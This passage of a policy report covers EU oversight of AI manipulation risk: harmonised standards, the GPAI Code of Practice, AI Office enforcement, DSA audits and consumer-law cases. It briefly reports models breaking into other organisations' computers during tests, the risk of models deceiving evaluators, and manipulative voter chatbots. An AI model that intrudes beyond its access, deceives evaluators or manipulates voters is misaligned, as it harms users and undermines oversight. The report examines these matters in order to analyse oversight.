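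A voter can therefore ask the European Commission for EN 18286, the cited standard on quality management. The Commission believes the ruling does not apply to drafts such as prEN 18228, because they have no legal effect yet. The voter could comment on the draft during the public enquiry, but would have a right to a free copy only once the committee has finished writing the standard.

### Challenging the content in court

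None of the three rulings settled whether a court can annul a harmonised standard because its content is wrong. Suppose the Commission cites prEN 18228, and a voter believes the standard lets providers accept too much manipulation. EU courts review the acts of EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, so she would probably have to challenge the Commission's decision to cite the standard. She could do this only if the decision directly affected her legal position. The decision gives chatbot providers an advantage, but a court might well conclude that it doesn't change her legal position.

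She could instead go to a national court, for example to contest an authority's refusal to act against the chatbot. The judge could ask the Court of Justice what the standard means, as the Irish judges did. It is less clear whether the judge could ask if the standard is valid. The law professor Olia Kanevskaia told Euronews (2024) that it "remains to be seen" whether the 2024 judgment would affect the liability of the Commission and the standards bodies for technical content.

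Governments have easier access to the EU courts, though not necessarily more success. Germany tried to overturn Commission decisions on standards for building products and lost its final appeal in 2020.

Even if a court accepted the voter's case, prEN 18228 sets no limit that the judges could find too high. She would have to argue that the Commission should not have accepted a standard without one. She would not need to challenge the standard at all if its Annex ZA excluded the provider's decision about acceptable risk, as the annex for medical devices does.

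### Who takes part in JTC 21

*Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, accuses technology companies of writing the rules for their own products. According to Euronews (2025), the group identified 143 members of JTC 21, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two. Civil society had 9 per cent.

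The European Commission disputes that industry dominates. It cites a questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This count may differ from Corporate Europe Observatory's mainly in how it treats consultants. If Corporate Europe Observatory had classed the 24 consultants in its count as independent, the corporate share would have been 38 per cent. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a consultant is independent or working for a technology company, because JTC 21 does not publish consultants' clients.

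The Commission has no official statistics of its own. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. The code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing, without consent, who else attended a meeting or whom they represent.

Some groups outside big business have influential positions. SBS, which represents small businesses, chairs Working Group 2, which is writing the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in every working group. The EU helps to pay for this, with grants averaging €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC for all their standardisation work.

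None of these organisations can vote on a finished standard, because only national standards bodies can. Shaw took part in JTC 21 for Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. In *Now that the AI Act has been politically agreed, what's next?* (2024), she reports that non-profit newcomers also struggle with registration requirements, meetings and the large number of documents.

The Commission considers industry's central role reasonable because turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. This argument is good when the subject is logging or cybersecurity, but an engineer at a chatbot company has no special knowledge of how much manipulation voters should have to tolerate.

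### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold them. By then the Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Observatory wanted the Commission to publish affiliations, minutes and working documents, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

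The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the AI standards involve broad discretionary choices as well as technical ones. She also questioned the Commission's statement, in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), that it "is not responsible for the content" that standards bodies produce. She found this hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*, in which the Court expected the Commission to monitor the work in detail.

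The European Commission replied in February 2026 that the quotation was incomplete. It accepts responsibility for monitoring the work and assessing the finished standards, but considers the standards bodies responsible for the technical content. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with the substance of a standard that follows the required procedure and matches the law's essential requirements.

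Under prEN 18228, nobody is clearly answerable for deciding how much manipulation is acceptable. The Commission leaves the standard's content to the committee, and the committee leaves the acceptable level to the provider. If the Commission cites the standard, the provider can say it followed a text the Commission approved.

The Commission also declined to apply to the committee the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that this would exclude companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise. That is a reason not to ban conflicts of interest, but publishing each expert's employer would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission replied that it would have to consider the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm their commercial interests.

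In April 2026 the European Ombudsman noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she made a series of suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures. She announced the request two days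 later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Ombudsman's finding counts against the claim that the Commission neglects its duties. But the finding does not give the public access to the committee's minutes, and the Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act on her suggestions.

### Advice from the Agency for Fundamental Rights

In January 2025 the Commission drafted an instruction to CEN and CENELEC to "gather relevant expertise" on fundamental rights, according to *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025). Davis and Schmidt welcome the instruction but note that critics still question the standards bodies' legitimacy.

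About a year later, CEN and CENELEC concluded a memorandum of understanding with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, an advisory body. *CEN-CENELEC and FRA Partnership Embeds Fundamental Rights into AI Standardization* (2026), an article from Nemko Digital, which sells AI compliance services, reports that under the agreement the agency will give JTC 21 research, expertise and formal guidance on building fundamental rights into technical specifications. The agency's director, Sirpa Rautio, argues that developers can prevent many risks by considering fundamental rights during design.

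The agency could, for example, advise the committee on whether to treat the manipulation of voters as a violation of human dignity, which no provider could call acceptable. But it has no vote, and the agreement came only a few months before prEN 18228 went to public enquiry in May 2026. Ongoing projects are confidential, according to ETUC's newsletter, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency's advice changes the text.

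*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes an earlier check, in which the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board would examine each proposed product law to ensure that it does not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. With such a check, the Board might have raised the question of acceptable risk before legislators adopted Article 9, but the check cannot help with a law already in force.

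### The safeguards in use

EN 18286 failed its first public enquiry, and the committee had to revise it. The European Commission also used its power of review in February 2025, when about a dozen officials examined all the draft AI standards. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together. The Commission separately rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the quality management requirement, partly because that standard uses a different concept of risk.

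The Commission will use a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC for the final review. One criterion is that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. The Commission apparently applies this criterion with some flexibility, since it cited EN 18286, which is largely about how a company organises itself. The checklist's rule against arbitrary choices will be difficult to apply to prEN 18228. The Commission plans to rely on its own staff for the review. It told the Ombudsman about their expertise in AI and standardisation, but did not mention specialists in fundamental rights.

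Public authorities can take part in JTC 21. The Commission has repeatedly encouraged them to, but has no official figures on how many do.

The Commission has not used common specifications for the AI Act. In February 2026 it had no plans to write any and intended to reconsider only if a finished standard proved inadequate. It might issue guidance to fill gaps caused by delays, but following guidance would not give a provider the presumption of conformity.

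Formal objections have worked before, as with the packaging standards. The procedure has had little time to work for AI, because the Commission cited the first standard only in October 2026. A voter cannot lodge an objection, but she can ask her government or a member of the European Parliament to seek one. Parliament could then publicly ask the Commission what manipulation is acceptable. To object, Parliament would have to argue that the standard does not satisfy Article 9, which requires risk to be acceptable but does not define "acceptable".

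## Supervision and case-by-case rulings as an alternative to certification

The EU already polices deception and manipulation by AI developers, online platforms and advertisers without a presumption of conformity from harmonised standards. Regulators and judges decide each case on its evidence, as critics such as Gornet and Maxwell would like. They have ruled on deception without a unit for measuring it, but some rulings took years. For the most capable AI models, the EU combines supervision with assessments that developers carry out before release.

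### Harmful manipulation in the code of practice

Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for developers whose models fall under Article 55 of the AI Act. The code lists harmful manipulation among four risks that every signatory must assess. The others are chemical, biological and similar weapons, loss of control over a model, and large-scale cyberattacks.

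The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The target must be a large population or people who make high-stakes decisions, so a chatbot that deceives one lonely user would fall outside the definition. Unlike Article 5, the definition includes persuasion, because a model that persuades unusually well could help someone sway an election.

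The chapter applies to models, not to the systems other companies build with them. A developer must consider how others are likely to use its model, but a campaign that builds a voter chatbot with it has no duties under the code.

The developer first writes scenarios, such as a campaign using the model to send every undecided voter a different message. The developer then gathers evidence, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It may release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

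### Tiers that the developer chooses

To decide what risk is acceptable, the developer defines risk tiers based on the model's capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. If tiers are unsuitable for another risk, the developer may use different criteria, but it must use tiers for manipulation. The risk estimate itself may be qualitative, such as "moderate" or "critical".

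Suppose a developer runs experiments like Google DeepMind's. It decides in advance that a model reaches the tier requiring extra safeguards if the share of people it persuades is at least 10 percentage points higher than the share persuaded by skilled humans. In the test, the model leads by 7 points, give or take 4. The code requires a safety margin for testing error, so the developer should allow for a true lead of 11 points and treat the tier as reached. It could then train the model to refuse requests for personalised political messages, and assess the risk again.

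The code does not set the figure of 10 points, so another developer could choose 20. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a process in which providers themselves determine whether the risk is acceptable. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the timing as an advantage, because companies have to choose the unacceptable level of risk before they are about to launch a model.

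The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, gives providers of high-risk systems a similar freedom. But most of them would assess their own systems without showing anyone the result before launch, whereas signatories of the code must send the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model. The report must explain why the risk is acceptable and when that explanation would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. An official could therefore read some of the persuasive conversations instead of relying on a score.

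Capability tiers measure how much a model can change people's minds by any means, so the developer does not have to distinguish manipulation from persuasion.

### Outside evaluators

Before release, qualified outsiders must also test the model for each systemic risk. They need expertise in the risk and enough time, which the code puts at at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Where appropriate, the developer must give them a version with fewer safeguards and access to the model's written reasoning. Tests must minimise the risk that the model deceives its evaluators. The AI Act does not explicitly require this precaution for a voter chatbot.

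Under one of the two exceptions, a developer can skip outside testing if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Developers could often have this difficulty with manipulation, because evaluating it is a young field.

The other exception covers a model that is no riskier than an earlier one. The model must score no higher than the earlier one on simple, up-to-date benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. If the benchmarks measure manipulation poorly, a more manipulative model could qualify.

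After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, again with an exception for similarly safe models. The developer normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 working days. A notified body that found a fault in a medical device would have no comparable right to publish it.

### What a signature is worth

Following the code does not create a presumption of conformity, and Samwald and colleagues state that it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. But signatories get more favourable treatment. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials focus on whether they follow the code. Developers that have not signed must show compliance in another way, such as by comparing their own measures with the code's, and may receive more requests for information and model access.

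The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, whose models and personal agents reach millions of people, is not on the list, so it has to satisfy Article 55 by other means for any model with systemic risk.

Outsiders can see little of what signatories have decided about manipulation, because the full reports go to the AI Office. Developers have to publish summaries only if these help to assess or reduce systemic risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers a template framework that includes manipulation as one of its four main risks, but each developer has to fill in the tiers.

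Google DeepMind's critical capability level is an example of a published tier. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The experiments behind the assessment produce numbers, but deciding what counts as substantial takes judgement. In April 2025, three months before the code appeared, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its own safety framework tracks. As a signatory to the code, it must still define a measurable tier for harmful manipulation.

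### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, require safeguards and have a model withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as the preferred first tool, with formal powers in reserve (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*).

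The office used those powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of the most capable models, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, mostly about safety and copyright.

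A second round of questions went to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

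In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers accidents during internal tests.

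None of the reported questions is specifically about manipulation, though those on Article 55 may include it. Manipulation also might not come to light the way these incidents did. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins that left traces on other organisations' computers, but a developer may not know that its model has manipulated voters.

The office has limited means of finding out for itself. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The think tank Pour Demain considers the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited by Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* As Uuk notes, Pour Demain and other groups have also told EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and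 that the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations.

### Audits of large platforms

The EU has more experience with the Digital Services Act (DSA), its 2022 law on online platforms. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks every year, including risks to elections, fundamental rights and mental well-being. They must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against these risks. The law sets no acceptable level for any of them.

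The platform chooses and pays an independent auditor, who checks its compliance at least once a year. The auditor's opinion on each duty can be positive, positive with comments or negative. The platform must publish the report, and has a month to respond to any recommendations.

The auditor must reach "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for a high but not absolute degree of confidence. Auditors of company accounts commonly treat an error of more than about 5 per cent of profit as serious enough to matter. Auditors of platforms have no such rule of thumb for deciding whether a platform's measures against election manipulation are good enough.

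In the first audit reports, published in late 2024, auditors relied partly on definitions and benchmarks that the platforms had written, because the DSA does not define words such as "effective". They could check whether a platform had listed its risks, consulted experts and recorded its reasons. Some auditors cautiously declined to give an opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which left the public without an independent view where compliance was most in doubt.

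The audits therefore support the critics of process standards more than the defenders. Requiring an outside auditor did not produce a benchmark for risks that lack one, and auditors used the platforms' own benchmarks instead. The reports may still help the Commission see what a platform knew and what it promised to do.

### The decision against X

The Commission has been more willing than auditors to judge deception directly. On 5 December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches: a blue checkmark that deceived users and exposed them to scams and impersonation, an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstacles for researchers who wanted data.

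Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Before Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, the company gave checkmarks to well-known accounts after confirming who ran them. X then sold checkmarks to subscribers without meaningfully checking their identity, and still described these subscribers as verified.

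The Commission reasoned that this made it hard for people to judge whether an account was genuine. The DSA does not require platforms to verify their users, but it prohibits them from falsely claiming to have done so. Article 25 sets no minimum share of users who must be misled. The law firm Goodwin (2025) concludes that a platform may be deceiving users if its badge implies an identity check but requires only payment.

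The size of the fine was also a matter of judgement. The Commission considered the gravity, duration and impact of the breaches (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*).

X, its parent company and Musk challenged the decision in three cases filed on 16 February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. In a statement reproduced by ADF International, a campaign group that opposes the fine, X complains of a superficial investigation and "a tortured interpretation" of the law. The EU's General Court will have to decide whether the Commission interpreted Article 25 correctly.

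X's checkmark was easier to investigate than a voter chatbot would be, because every user saw the same symbol and investigators could compare what it implied with what X did. A chatbot may tell each voter something different in private, and its claims may all be true.

### Raspberry tea and the average consumer

Judges have long dealt with true statements that mislead. EU consumer law forbids traders from misleading the average consumer, even with accurate information, if this is likely to affect decisions such as whether to buy. Food labelling law also uses this hypothetical consumer as its standard.

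In *Teekanne* (C-195/14), a German consumer association objected to a fruit tea whose box showed raspberries and vanilla flowers. The tea contained no raspberry, vanilla or flavouring made from them, though its list of ingredients was correct. A regional court found the box misleading in 2012. An appeal court disagreed the next year, reasoning that the average consumer would read the list.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in June 2015 that a correct ingredients list may not be enough to dispel a false impression. A judge must look at the whole package, including the words, pictures, colours and layout, and ask what an average consumer would believe. The German court found the box misleading in December 2015, and neither court had to determine what percentage of shoppers expected raspberries.

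This test can catch conduct that a cap on false statements would miss. A shopping assistant that showed a customer only alarming reviews of a rival product might be misleading even if every review were genuine. In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), a 2024 case about insurance sold alongside loans, the Court of Justice added that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions.

However, consumer law would not help a voter manipulated by a political party, because it covers only traders' attempts to influence commercial decisions. An authority would have to use Article 5 of the AI Act, which takes the idea of the average person from consumer law but also requires significant harm.

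### Speed, harm and certainty

Supervisors can use evidence that does not exist before a system is launched. For example, they could examine a campaign's instructions to its chatbot and a sample of real conversations to establish why the chatbot mentioned burglaries to an anxious voter, which they could not learn from any test score.

The main cost is time, although cases differ greatly.

| Case | First formal step | Result | Time taken |
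|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry tea | Regional court ruling, March 2012 | Final German ruling, December 2015 | 3 years 9 months |
| X's checkmark | Commission proceedings, 18 December 2023 | Fine, 5 December 2025, then an appeal | Almost 2 years |
| TikTok Lite rewards | Commission proceedings, 22 April 2024 | Binding promise to end the scheme, 5 August 2024 | 15 weeks |

If a case took as long as the one against X, a decision about a chatbot launched two months before an election would come almost two years after the vote. The TikTok case shows that a supervisor can act much sooner. TikTok Lite, an app launched in France and Spain, rewarded users with points for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission feared that the rewards would be addictive, particularly for children, and threatened to suspend them. TikTok stopped them two days after the proceedings began.

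The Commission could move quickly because the DSA requires a platform to assess the risks of such a feature before launching it. Officials believed that TikTok had not done so, and they could act without proof that anyone had become addicted. The case also moved quickly because TikTok gave in, whereas X fought. Supervision therefore need not wait for harm, but in this case it depended on the same kind of documented assessment that defenders of process standards want.

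Case-by-case rulings also give providers less certainty than a presumption of conformity would. The tea company won in one court and lost in another on the same facts. For manipulation, a standard would remove only part of this uncertainty, because the presumption does not cover Article 5.
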